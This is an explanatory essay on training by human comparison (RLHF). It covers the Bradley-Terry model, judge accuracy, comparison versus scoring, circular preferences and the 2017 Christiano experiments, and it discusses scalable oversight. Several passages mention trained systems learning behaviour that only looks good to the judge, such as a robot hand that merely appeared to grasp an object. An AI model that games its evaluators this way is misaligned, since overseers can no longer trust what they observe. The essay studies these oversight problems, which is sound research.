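# Whether a human must be able to tell which of two AI behaviours is better for training by comparison to work

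## How training by comparison works and what it asks of the judge

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training AI systems on people's judgements of what the systems do. In the most common form, a person compares two behaviours, such as two answers to the same question or two clips of a simulated robot, and says which is better. Training uses many such choices in place of a written definition of good behaviour. Developers use RLHF mainly to turn language models into assistants that follow instructions, and researchers have also applied it to robots, games and image generators.

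Training by comparison is attractive because many goals are hard to define. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a reward, a number that usually comes from a formula written in advance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. It is unclear how to write a formula for either task, and a rough approximation often produces a robot that scores well without doing what anyone wanted. A person can still watch two attempts and pick the better one.

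In training by comparison, the judge is whoever chooses between two behaviours. A behaviour's true quality is how good it is by the standard the judge would apply with full information and unlimited time. The method makes the comparison assumption, which is that the judge can tell, more often than chance, which of two behaviours has the higher true quality. Nobody would doubt this for two short clips of a robot, one walking and one on its back. It is much less obvious for two long proofs or two large programs, and researchers disagree about how far this limits the method and whether the judge has to be an unaided human. How much the assumption matters depends on how the training uses the judge's choices.

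### The loop

The 2017 system has two neural networks. The policy controls the robot or plays the game. The reward model takes in a piece of behaviour and puts out a score. Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it so that its behaviour earns a higher score from the reward model.
2. The program cuts pairs of short clips out of what the policy has done and sends them to a judge, who picks one of each pair.
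3. A separate training procedure adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the choices collected so far.

The adjusted reward model is used to train the policy further, the changed policy produces new clips, and the cycle repeats. The judge does not have to keep up with the policy. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds, and their contractors took three to five seconds to compare the average pair. This feedback covered less than 1% of what the policy did, and the reward model scored the rest.

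The contractors worked from a short description of each task and a general instruction to pick the clip in which "better things happen". For one hopping robot, that meant picking the clip where the robot had moved further to the right, with height as the tiebreaker. Contractors could choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The program stored a tie as half a vote for each clip and left "can't tell" pairs out of the data. Contractors were told to answer "can't tell" only when truly confused, but to expect this often on one task, where a pendulum could swing off the side of the screen.

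This option is of limited help. It removes the pairs on which the judge knows he cannot tell which behaviour is better, but keeps those on which he is confident and wrong. The reward model also still scores behaviours like those in the dropped pairs, by extrapolating from other pairs.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the stages in which the same loop usually runs for language models. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. They then have it write two answers to each of many prompts, collect the judges' choices, and fit a reward model to those choices. The reward model is often a copy of the same language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, the score. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to raise the score of the model's answers minus a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting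 point. The penalty matters because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to the compared answers it was trained on.

### Who the judges are in 2026

The judges are mostly paid workers, as far as anyone outside the companies knows. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on the method, Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the comparison data for the most popular language models. Developers usually hire them through specialised vendors. A smaller contract costs around $500,000. A typical one delivers data in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the buyer can expect to throw away a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones.

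Users also act as judges. ChatGPT has shown people two answers side by side and asked them to choose, other products collect a thumbs up or down on a single answer, and image generators record which of several pictures a user picks. Some companies train on these choices, and others use them only to evaluate their models. The third kind of judge is another AI model, which many teams use because human data costs so much. Lambert writes that outsiders don't know the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models. No open model had come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers gathered it, so outsiders can do little to check how good the judges were.

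The form of the question put to the judge has changed too. In *Lecture 8* of the course that goes with the book, Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and the eight-point scale behind early versions of Claude, which had no tie and so forced the judge to prefer one behaviour. Neither scale lets the judge answer "can't tell". Whatever the scale, almost everyone then reduces the answer to one chosen and one rejected behaviour.

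### From choices to scores

A choice says only "this one", while reinforcement learning needs a number. The usual bridge is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives every behaviour a score $r$ and makes the probability that the judge prefers A to B depend on the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

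Suppose A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1. Then $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^1$ about 2.72, and 7.39 divided by their sum is 0.73, so the judge should pick A 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because only the difference matters. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings work the same way, in that the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other.

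Fitting the reward model runs this backwards, from choices to scores. Training looks for the scores that make the following quantity, the cross-entropy loss, as small as possible over all the pairs in the data:

$$L = -\sum \left[ \mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A) \right]$$

Here $\mu_A$ is 1 if the judge chose A and 0 if the judge chose B, $\mu_B$ is the reverse, and both are one half if there is a tie. The loss is low when the current scores give a high probability to the judge's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the judge picks A and 1.31 if the judge picks B.

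Each label changes the score gap in proportion to the probability that the scores had given to the other choice. If the scores gave A a probability of 0.73, a label for A widens the gap in proportion to 0.27, and a label for B narrows it in proportion to 0.73. These changes cancel out when judges pick A in 73 cases out of 100. The score gap therefore reflects only how often judges choose one sort of behaviour over another.

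In language-model data, a given answer typically appears in only one comparison, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. The reward model therefore has to pool labels across answers with similar features, much as a sports analyst estimates a new team's strength from its line-up. Sun, Shen and Ton prove that, given enough labels, some regularity conditions and a particular kind of judge, the fitted scores converge on the true ones up to an additive constant.

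### What the formula makes of the judge

Sun and colleagues assume that each behaviour has a definite true score, and that the judge perceives this score with some error and picks whichever behaviour seems to score higher. If the difference between the two errors follows the same logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) centred on zero for every pair, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. The formula therefore describes a judge who makes random errors, which favour neither side and become less common as the difference in quality grows. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, calls the Bradley-Terry model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

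If the judges instead see every long answer as one point better than it is, the fitted gap between a long answer and a short one will be the true gap plus one, and a long answer that is really one point worse will come out level. More labels will make the estimate more precise but won't remove the error, because it is systematic and nothing in the loss distinguishes it from quality. This example is simplified, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for longer answers, and for fluent wrong ones, among the common errors in preference data.

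A judge can also miss something entirely. Several of the robot tasks that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 came with a built-in penalty for large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. They removed the penalty because a person watching a clip cannot see torque. Comparisons of those clips could hardly have taught the policy to avoid large torques, since it learns what the task is only from the labels.

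The labels also don't show whether either behaviour was good. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often only the better of the two, and that both may be wrong. This does little harm, because training relies only on how the two compare. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding any constant to all the scores for a given prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy.

The labels alone do not show how reliable the judge is. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a common extension of the formula that multiplies the scores by a "rationality coefficient". When the coefficient is zero, the judge chooses at random, and as it grows, he gets closer to always being right. But a reliable judge comparing behaviours that differ slightly can make the same pattern of choices as an unreliable judge comparing behaviours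 that differ a lot. Telling the two judges apart requires an outside standard of quality. Christiano and colleagues simply assumed that the judge answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. Under that assumption, the predicted choice is never more than 95% certain, however large the difference.

A newer technique, direct preference optimisation (DPO), does not change the judge's task. Rafailov and colleagues showed that, given the penalty for drifting, the scores can be calculated from the best policy for them. An answer's score corresponds to how much more probable the trained model makes it than the starting model did. With that quantity in the Bradley-Terry formula, the cross-entropy loss trains the language model directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025)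 credits DPO with simpler implementation and steadier training. DPO still needs the same pairs of chosen and rejected answers, and it does not correct wrong labels.

### How much the judge has to get right

People who say that the judge "must be able to tell" may mean claims of quite different strength.

The strictest requirement would be that the judge is right on every pair. Christiano and colleagues define this case formally. A reward function generates the judge's preferences if the judge prefers one clip to another whenever the first clip's total reward is higher. They built a simulated judge of this kind to evaluate their method. Human judges fall well short of this standard. In the studies that Kaufmann and colleagues collect, researchers comparing summaries agreed with one another about 73% of the time, as did hired labellers who had passed a screening for a different task. Agreement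 does not guarantee accuracy, but two judges who applied the same standard and were right on every pair would never disagree. An automated check in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flagged about 39% of the labels in a well-known human dataset as possibly wrong. If training required a perfect judge, it would not work with human judges. The Bradley-Terry formula also does not suit a perfect judge very well, because the loss keeps falling as the scores move apart and no finite gap minimises it.

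The comparison assumption defined above is much milder, requiring only that the judge is right more often than chance. Sun and colleagues give it a precise form in which the probability of a correct choice lies between one half and one and rises with the difference in true quality. Better-than-chance accuracy can be enough because, if the judge is right more than half the time on a given kind of pair, most labels for that kind are correct, and a reward model that follows the majority ranks the behaviours correctly. Many uses of a reward model require only this ranking. But the formal guarantee Sun and colleagues give requires more than a slight edge, and in its neatest version the judge must be nearly always right on most pairs.

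How often a judge is right also depends on how much the paired answers differ in quality. In one case that Sun and colleagues calculate, both answers come from the same model, their quality follows a bell curve, and the judge labels about 67% of pairs correctly. The figure rises to 84% if the judge is roughly three times as sensitive to differences in quality, or if the answers vary roughly three times as much. A reward model can still learn from labels that contain many random errors. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped labels at random and found that the reward model's accuracy fell to chance only when half of them were wrong.

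The weakest version of the requirement is that the judge be right on average over the pairs that steer training. He can still be worse than chance on some kinds of pair. A judge who always picks the worse of two advanced proofs does little damage to a system that seldom writes proofs. But a judge who is right on 95% of all pairs may be a bad one if the other 5% contain the behaviour that training is moving the system towards.

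Some pairs affect the reward model more than others, partly because of the arithmetic of training and partly because of which pairs are sampled. Labels that contradict the current scores change the model most, as the worked example showed. Close pairs also seem to matter more than clear ones. When Wu swapped 30% of the labels, a small reward model reversed 40% of its preferences if the swaps fell on the closest pairs and 23% if they fell on the clearest. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when judges' choices do not fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, the best-fitting reward model depends on which behaviours were compared. A single scale of scores cannot then match all the judges' choices, and the fit favours the pairs that appear most often.

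The weakest version is therefore a claim about the policy as well as the judge, because the policy supplies the pairs and training changes the policy. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start, one system learned to play Pong without ever losing or scoring a point. For a similar reason, developers of language models prefer to collect comparisons on answers from the current model or a closely related one. New labels keep the reward model up to date with the system's behaviour, but they also require the judge to compare different answers each time. A judge who was right on average about earlier answers may not be right about the new ones.

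## The case for comparison: people can recognise what they cannot demonstrate

Researchers turned to training by comparison partly for tasks that nobody could demonstrate to a machine. One example is swarm robotics, where many simple robots must act together. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, explain that the expert knows what the swarm as a whole should do, but can hardly write a reward for the individual robot or demonstrate its part. The expert can still rank the attempts he sees. In their system, the robot shows a new behaviour, the expert says whether it beats the best one so far, and the program revises its estimate of what he wants before picking the next behaviour. In two simulated tests, getting an underpowered car up a hill and planning cancer treatment, a couple of dozen rankings were enough to produce a competent policy.

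Christiano and colleagues followed the same basic approach in 2017. Their first requirement was that a method work where people "can only *recognize* the desired behavior, but not necessarily demonstrate it". Their main change to the judge's job was to have people compare short clips instead of complete runs. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work, using less than ten times as much human time.

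### What a demonstration requires

In training by demonstration, a person performs the task and the system either copies the person (imitation learning) or infers the person's goal and pursues it (inverse reinforcement learning). Both approaches need somebody who can do the task, ideally with the system's own body. A person can't easily demonstrate hopping on one leg by setting the forces at each joint of a simulated robot. *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (2019) mentions other tasks that would take a prohibitive number of demonstrations, and some that only a skilled expert could demonstrate.

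Even someone who does a task well can be a bad model for a system with different abilities. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, gives an example in *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital. A person stacking blocks into a tower succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds. The other 5% of the time, the tower collapses after the second block. The robot learning from this person is clumsier, and its tower always falls if it works that fast. It should work slowly, but the person never does, so the robot has no slow demonstrations to copy. It can, however, reproduce the occasional collapse perfectly. An imitator may well rush and fail, because this at least resembles something the person does.

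The person could slow down to give the robot an example it can copy. This may be harder than the task itself, since he would have to understand in detail what the robot can and cannot do. A judge who compares attempts doesn't need to know this to pick a tower that is standing over one that is in pieces.

Inferring the person's aim has a different problem. If he always builds a perfect tower quickly, his behaviour gives no evidence about which imperfections he would accept. A robot that can build a tall tower or a stable one, but not both, cannot learn from watching him which he would prefer. A judge can tell it which is better after looking at a tower of each kind.

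An advantage of imitation is that a system that only copies people will not deliberately do things no person would do. Comparison gives up this advantage, because a system trained to win comparisons may find strange ways of winning them. The robot can discover slow stacking because it isn't limited to copying people, but for the same reason it can also discover behaviour that merely looks good to the judge.

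### Why compare instead of scoring

A judge who cannot demonstrate a task could still score each behaviour out of ten, which would be simpler in one respect because reinforcement learning needs a number anyway. Christiano argues against this in *Optimizing with comparisons*, also on Arbital. When he imagines himself as the rater, he finds it hard to say how good an action is in isolation, because his answer depends on what the system is capable of and what else it could have done.

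Christiano's more technical objection to scoring is that scores have to be both sensitive and consistent. Training can only reward an improvement that changes the score, so if a judge gives two answers a 7 and the second is slightly better, the system gains nothing by writing the second. The judge could use finer marks, such as 7.1 and 7.2, but would then have to apply the same standard to within a tenth of a point over thousands of answers. A slightly generous mood would change the score by more than the improvement does. Christiano thinks the problem is especially serious early in training, when all the outputs are bad and a judge might reasonably give every one a zero, even though some are closer to what the judge wants than others.

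Comparison helps because some errors affect both behaviours equally. Suppose the judge's impression of each behaviour is the sum of its true quality $q$, an error $m$ that comes from his mood or current standard, and an error $e$ that is specific to the behaviour. If he judges A and B together, the difference between his impressions is

$$(q_A + m + e_A) - (q_B + m + e_B) = (q_A - q_B) + (e_A - e_B)$$

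and $m$ has dropped out. If he scores A on Monday and B on Friday, $m$ may have changed in between, and the change stays in the result.

Christiano hopes for more than this, suggesting that the error in a comparison might depend on how much the two options differ and not on how good or bad each one is. His example is a judge who wants to know how a cup of coffee will affect Alice's life. The judge could estimate how happy she will be in a year with and without the coffee, then subtract. Each estimate has to account for her health, her job and everything else that might affect her. It could easily be wrong by 10 points out of 100, while the coffee might change her happiness by only a hundredth of a point, so the result would be almost entirely noise. If the judge instead asks directly which option is better, he can ignore her job and her health, which are the same either way, and think about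 the coffee.

The argument is plausible for cases like the coffee, but it has limits. If errors shrank in exact proportion to the difference between two behaviours, judges would be as accurate on close pairs as on clear ones, whereas the Bradley-Terry formula assumes they are less accurate on close pairs. The term $e_A - e_B$ also remains after the subtraction. Comparison therefore helps by removing the errors that two behaviours share, but it does not remove a bias towards one kind of behaviour, such as long answers.

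### Evidence that people compare better than they score

According to *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), comparisons are popular because people assume they are easier to make than absolute judgements. Shah, Parekh and colleagues tested this assumption in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014). They ran seven experiments, each with 100 people, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Some participants gave a number for every item, such as the age of a person in a photograph. Others saw the same items in pairs and picked the one with the higher number. The researchers then converted the scores into comparisons, counting a tie as half an error, and checked which group had ordered the items more accurately.

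| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Time comparing | Time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
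| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

The times are medians for the whole task. Taglines and search results had no correct answer, so "errors" there means how often participants disagreed with one another.

Comparing produced better orderings than scoring every time. This is surprising because scores show both which of two items is better and by how much. If people compared two items by scoring each in their heads, asking them for comparisons could not produce better orderings than asking them for scores. Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare in this way.

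The size of the advantage varies a great deal, though. When people estimated the distances between cities, their estimates put the distances in the right order hardly more often than chance. Comparing the distances directly cut these errors by almost two thirds. With spelling mistakes, comparing only reduced the error rate from 46% to 40% (guessing would give 50%). Comparing did little for people who could not reliably tell which paragraph had more mistakes.

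A comparison also carries less information than a score, because it has only two possible results, while a score from 0 to 100 has about a hundred. Shah and colleagues work out how this affects accuracy when $n$ judgements are spread evenly over $d$ items. The smallest average squared error that any method can guarantee from scores is $d\sigma_c^2/n$, where $\sigma_c$ is the typical error in one score. The smallest from comparisons is some constant times $d\sigma_o^2/n$, where $\sigma_o$ is the typical error in judging a difference. Both shrink at the same rate as $n$ grows, so comparisons give a smaller error if $\sigma_o$ is small enough relative to $\sigma_c$. It is hard to say how small, because the theorem only places the constant within a range whose top is at least 400,000 times its bottom. The practical advice is to try both kinds of question on a few items with known answers.

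More recently, Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, reanalysed data from 50 evaluators who had watched AI systems learn three simple games, for five or ten minutes each, while giving a running score between −1 and 1. The evaluators often gave very different scores to nearly identical clips from different moments, most visibly in the two games that involve searching and exploring. Ji and Chen think the evaluators' expectations rose over time. An evaluator might reward the system for wandering about early on and later penalise it for not heading to the goal.

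If an evaluator's standard drifts slowly, two scores given within a few seconds of each other should still be comparable. Ji and Chen therefore took ten consecutive clips at a time, covering five seconds, and formed all 45 possible pairs. They treated the clip with the higher score as preferred, unless the gap was below 5% of the scale, which they treated as a tie. They fitted a reward model to these pairs for each evaluator and let training continue after the evaluator had left. Their baseline was an earlier method that fits the reward model to the raw scores.

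With the 15 evaluators who had done best on cognitive tests, the pairs beat the raw scores in all three games. With all 50 evaluators, the pairs did slightly worse than the raw scores in one game, Find Treasure. A second version had the 50 reward models vote on each pair and used the share of votes as the label. This version did best with both groups, and in two games it beat a reward that experts had written by hand.

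This study's results are good evidence that scores drift, and that turning scores into local comparisons removes some of the drift. But nobody in the study compared two clips, so the results don't show that the same evaluators would have judged better if they had seen the clips side by side. Some of the benefit might also come from getting 45 training examples out of ten scores, although the method did worse when Ji and Chen formed pairs without the five-second limit.

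Inconsistent scores do not always prevent training from working either. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) trained simulated robots on ratings from eight people, who often gave different ratings to clips in which the robot had earned about the same true reward. The robots did only slightly worse than others trained on consistent, computer-generated ratings. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), reports that developers of language models often keep ratings as supplementary data. Some also make pairs from ratings by matching the highest-rated answer with a random lower-rated one.

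### When preferences run in a circle

Unlike scores, comparisons don't have to put behaviours in a single order. For example, of three summaries of the same document, A might be the most accurate, followed by B and then C. B might be the shortest, followed by C and then A, and C the clearest, followed by A and then B. A judge who picks whichever summary is better on two of these three qualities will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these choices, since A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

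Christiano's answer is to treat training as a zero-sum game between two players. Each proposes a behaviour, the judge picks one, and the player who proposed it gains a point while the other loses one. The same system can play both sides. Training then aims for an equilibrium, a policy that no other policy can beat on average. If the judge's choices do follow a single ranking, the equilibrium is to produce the best behaviour every time, so the game includes ordinary training as a special case.

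With the three summaries, a policy that always wrote A would lose every time to one that always wrote C. A policy that always wrote C would lose to one that always wrote B, which would lose to one that always wrote A. The only equilibrium is to write each summary a third of the time. A policy that does this wins a third of the time, loses a third of the time and faces an identical summary the remaining third, whatever its opponent writes.

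The mixture becomes uneven if the judge is surer about some pairs than others. Say he prefers A to B 80% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. Subtracting losses from wins gives average payoffs of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 for the winning side. If the policy writes the summaries with probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$, no summary can have an advantage against the mixture, so

$$0.6\,p_B - 0.2\,p_C = 0, \qquad 0.4\,p_C - 0.6\,p_A = 0, \qquad 0.2\,p_A - 0.4\,p_B = 0$$

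The solution is to write A a third of the time, B a sixth and C half. A Bradley-Terry reward model instead scores A highest. With 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 120 times in total and B and C win 90 each, so the best-fitting scores put A about 0.4 above the other two, which are tied. Training on those scores pushes the policy towards always writing A, even though the judge prefers C to A 60% of the time.

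The equilibrium's guarantee is fairly weak. For any behaviour the policy produces and any rival, there is some third option against which that behaviour does at least as well as the rival does. In the example, C usually beats A, but A beats B 80% of the time while C beats B only 30% of the time. So C is not reliably better than A, and the policy may keep producing both. Christiano considers the equilibrium the only solution that could make sense here, though he says this does not prove it sensible. He thinks it is good enough for most of the uses he has in mind.

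Circles may be common. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) considers groups of at least three judges, each with a consistent ranking. Under two simple models of how those rankings vary, a circle in the majority's preferences becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) ranked language models by majority vote among three measures, such as accuracy, running time and length of output, and found at least one circle in 51 of the 57 subjects of a standard knowledge test. The search tried every choice of three from six measures, which made a circle easier to find. When the judge is a language model, its choices can also look circular because they mix several orderings, each of them consistent, according to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026).

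Several groups have since built training methods on the game. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) have a single policy play against itself without a reward model, and prove that the method copes with circular preferences. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) uses the game to train image generators. A policy that keeps switching to whatever beats its current behaviour can cycle indefinitely without reaching the equilibrium. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds a possible instability in simple self-play and adds a stabilising step before applying the method to language models.

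Circular preferences complicate the comparison assumption. If the judge's mistakes cause the circle, a correct order exists, but playing the game does not recover it because the payoffs are those same mistaken choices. If the circle comes from weighing accuracy against brevity and clarity, the judge may have made no mistake. There is then no fact about which summary is best until somebody decides how much each quality counts.

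### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested their method mainly on tasks that already had a reward formula. They hid the formula from the system during training and used it afterwards to measure the system's performance. This let them compare human judges with a simulated, or "synthetic", judge that made no errors. They also trained systems by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

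The experiments used 700 human comparisons for each of eight simulated robot tasks. Human labels were between half as useful and just as useful as the same number of synthetic labels, except on the task with a four-legged robot called Ant, where human labels produced significantly better results. The contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this guided learning better than the small bonus for staying upright in the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the method did slightly better on average than training on the true reward, probably because the reward model also assigned reward to behaviour that usually leads up to success.

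Seven Atari games were harder and took 5,500 human comparisons each. In most of them, training on human labels worked about as well as training on synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often matched training on 40% fewer synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the shortfall, including mistakes, disagreement between contractors and the uneven pace at which labels came in. On the driving game Enduro, a system trained on human labels did better than one trained on the true reward with a comparable algorithm. A system that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom earns points to learn from, but the contractors tended to favour clips in which it was at least getting closer to overtaking.

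In the best-known result, a one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips and land upright. No reward formula existed for this, so one of the researchers compared clips, making 900 comparisons in less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) adds that the robot practised for about 70 hours of simulated time, and that the team spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand and got a less elegant flip. The team also taught a two-legged robot to run on one leg with 800 comparisons, and a car in Enduro to keep level with the traffic with about 1,300.

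These results support the claim that people can teach what they can only recognise, at least for movements that are easy to see. They are a less precise measure of how good the human judges were, because each human result on the robot and Atari tasks comes from a single training run, while the synthetic results average three or five. On two of the robot tasks, one of the researchers did the judging instead of a contractor. OpenAI warned that the method is only as good as the judge's sense of what looks right, citing a robot hand that had learned only to look as if it were grasping an object.

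Christiano and colleagues say that they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, but they report no measurements of this. They did test whether comparisons are better to train on when the judge makes no mistakes. On the robot tasks, learning from synthetic comparisons worked much better than learning from exact scores, so part of the case for comparison has nothing to do with human psychology. The probable reason is that the scores varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict. On the Atari games, where the program had reduced all rewards to a small range, neither was consistently better.

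Judges needed some time just to work out what was happening in a very short clip, while for longer clips the time they took rose in step with the clip's length. The researchers chose roughly the shortest clips for which this second pattern held. For a given number of clips, the system learned more from longer ones, and in the Atari games longer clips were often easier to compare because they gave more context.

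This may explain the one clear failure. In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colour while avoiding enemies. The system never learned to finish the first level with human judges, but with synthetic judges it eventually did nearly as well as a system trained on the game's real score. The synthetic judge had access to the reward earned in each clip, while a person had to work it out from less than two seconds of play. Christiano and colleagues suspect that these short clips were confusing and hard to judge, although they did not test longer ones. If they are right, the contractors had trouble because of the clips' length, since they had played the game for five minutes beforehand and knew what counted as good play.

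## The view that the limit is only data and effort

The Qbert result suggests a simple remedy, which is to show the contractors longer clips and pay them for the extra time. More generally, one could hold that only data and effort limit training by comparison. On this view, a judge who is right slightly more often than chance is good enough, because random errors average out over many labels, and a judge who does no better than chance needs more time to look.

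Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable Oversight as a Quantitative Rather Than Qualitative Problem*, defends something close to this view for AI systems that are not much smarter than people. He considers a system that takes many actions, each of which a person would understand after investigating it for long enough. He finds it implausible that people who spent the whole project's budget on checking one dangerous action would miss the danger. But they must divide the budget among a great many actions, and how much they spend on each determines how subtle a problem they can catch. In an example from the discussion of his post, a system adds a feature to a large program, and a reviewer has to rate the change and work out whether it opens a security hole. The reviewer can read the surrounding code, the tests and a record of everything the system did, if he has the time.

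There is a good argument for this view. The definition of true quality includes unlimited time, so giving the judge more time should bring the judgement closer to it, if the information is available. Shlegeris accepts that some actions could be so subtle that checking them would cost more than the whole project. In those cases, it makes no difference whether checking is impossible or just too expensive.

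### How many labels it takes

Suppose several judges label the same pair independently, and each is right with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the judge's edge over guessing. The majority goes wrong only if the share of correct labels comes out at least $\varepsilon$ below its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits the chance of this after $n$ labels:

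$$P(\text{majority wrong}) \le \exp(-2n\varepsilon^2)$$

To keep this chance below some small number $\delta$, set the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solve for $n$:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

The formula is cautious, and fewer than half as many labels are usually enough. For a 5% chance of a wrong majority, the numbers are:

| Chance that each label is right | Labels according to the formula | Labels actually needed |
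|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 3 |
| 75% | 24 | 9 |
| 60% | 150 | about 65 |
| 55% | 600 | about 270 |
| 51% | 15,000 | about 6,800 |

Halving the judge's advantage over chance quadruples the number of labels needed. Settling one pair with 270 labels takes 18 minutes with clips that take four seconds to compare, but almost seven working weeks if each comparison takes an hour.

If labels are right 50% of the time, no number of them is enough, because they contain no information about which behaviour is better. Below 50%, adding labels makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If each label is wrong 55% of the time, the majority of 270 labels is wrong 95% of the time.

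The square also makes it worthwhile to spend more time on each label. Doubling a small edge cuts the number of labels needed to a quarter, which saves time overall even if each label takes three times as long. If a reviewer is right 55% of the time after five minutes with a program and 75% after an hour, settling a pair takes about 22 hours of quick reviews or nine hours of careful ones. Shlegeris raises the possibility that, if larger models learn more from each label, the best way to train the first very powerful systems may be to collect far fewer labels than developers do today and spend much more on each.

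But slow labels cause another problem. Shlegeris distinguishes between producing too few labels and producing them too late, and notes that training with continuous feedback works less well when the labels are late. By the time a judge finishes a week-long evaluation, the policy may no longer behave the way it did when the judge started.

Developers rarely need to settle each pair separately, because a reward model pools evidence from different pairs. Suppose judges compare 270 pairs of programs, once each. In every pair, only one program handles errors properly, and judges favour it 55% of the time. Each label is very weak evidence, but if the programs' other differences vary at random, the 270 labels together are enough to show that handling errors is better. The reward model can then apply this to programs that nobody has compared. The number of labels needed therefore depends on how many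 separate things the reward model has to learn about quality, which may be far smaller than the number of pairs. Pooling also spreads systematic errors, such as a preference for longer answers, to behaviours that nobody has compared.

### Making the judge's time go further

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a preference label as a single bit of information. That is the most a label can carry. By the usual measure of information, a label that is right 90% of the time carries about half a bit about which behaviour is better, and one that is right 55% of the time carries less than a hundredth of a bit. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) write in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that an hour of human work yields a few hundred bits.

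The biggest saving comes from the reward model. Christiano and colleagues estimated that it cut the feedback needed by a factor of about a thousand. For an Atari game with 5,000 labels, they put the human work at five hours, or about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing at about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns. But anyone can judge those clips within seconds, and the labels would cost far more if each comparison took an expert a day.

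Another way to save effort is to choose which pairs the judge sees. The 2017 program trained three reward models on different samples of the labels and drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed. It sent the judge the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most, since a pair whose result they all predict confidently is unlikely to improve them much. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues found that it gave no benefit and slowed their training.

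The method did better in Lee, Smith and colleagues' *B-Pref* (2021), a set of standard tests for training by comparison. On a task with a four-legged robot, choosing the pairs with the most uncertain reward-model predictions worked better than choosing pairs at random, even though the simulated judge judged more of the chosen pairs to be ties. One worry about the method is that pairs that are hard for the reward model may also be hard for the judge, but here that did not cancel the gain.

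A third approach is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the system acts in many cases, gets a verdict on only a few of them, and has to do well in all. Suppose a proper evaluation takes a week, so developers can afford one for only 1% of pairs. They pick these at random, and use the reward model's prediction for the rest. Write $s$ for the careful verdict on a pair (1 if A is better, 0 if B is), $\hat{s}$ for the reward model's prediction, and $p$ for the chance that the pair gets a careful evaluation. The training signal is $\hat{s}$ for an unevaluated pair and $\hat{s} + (s - \hat{s})/p$ for an evaluated one. On average this comes to

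$$\hat{s} + p \cdot \frac{s - \hat{s}}{p} = s$$

so the average signal equals the careful verdict even if the reward model is biased. For example, the reward model might give A an 80% chance of being better when B is really better. In 99 cases out of 100 the signal is 0.8, which is wrong. In the remaining case it is $0.8 - 0.8/0.01 = -79.2$, and the average over all 100 is exactly zero.

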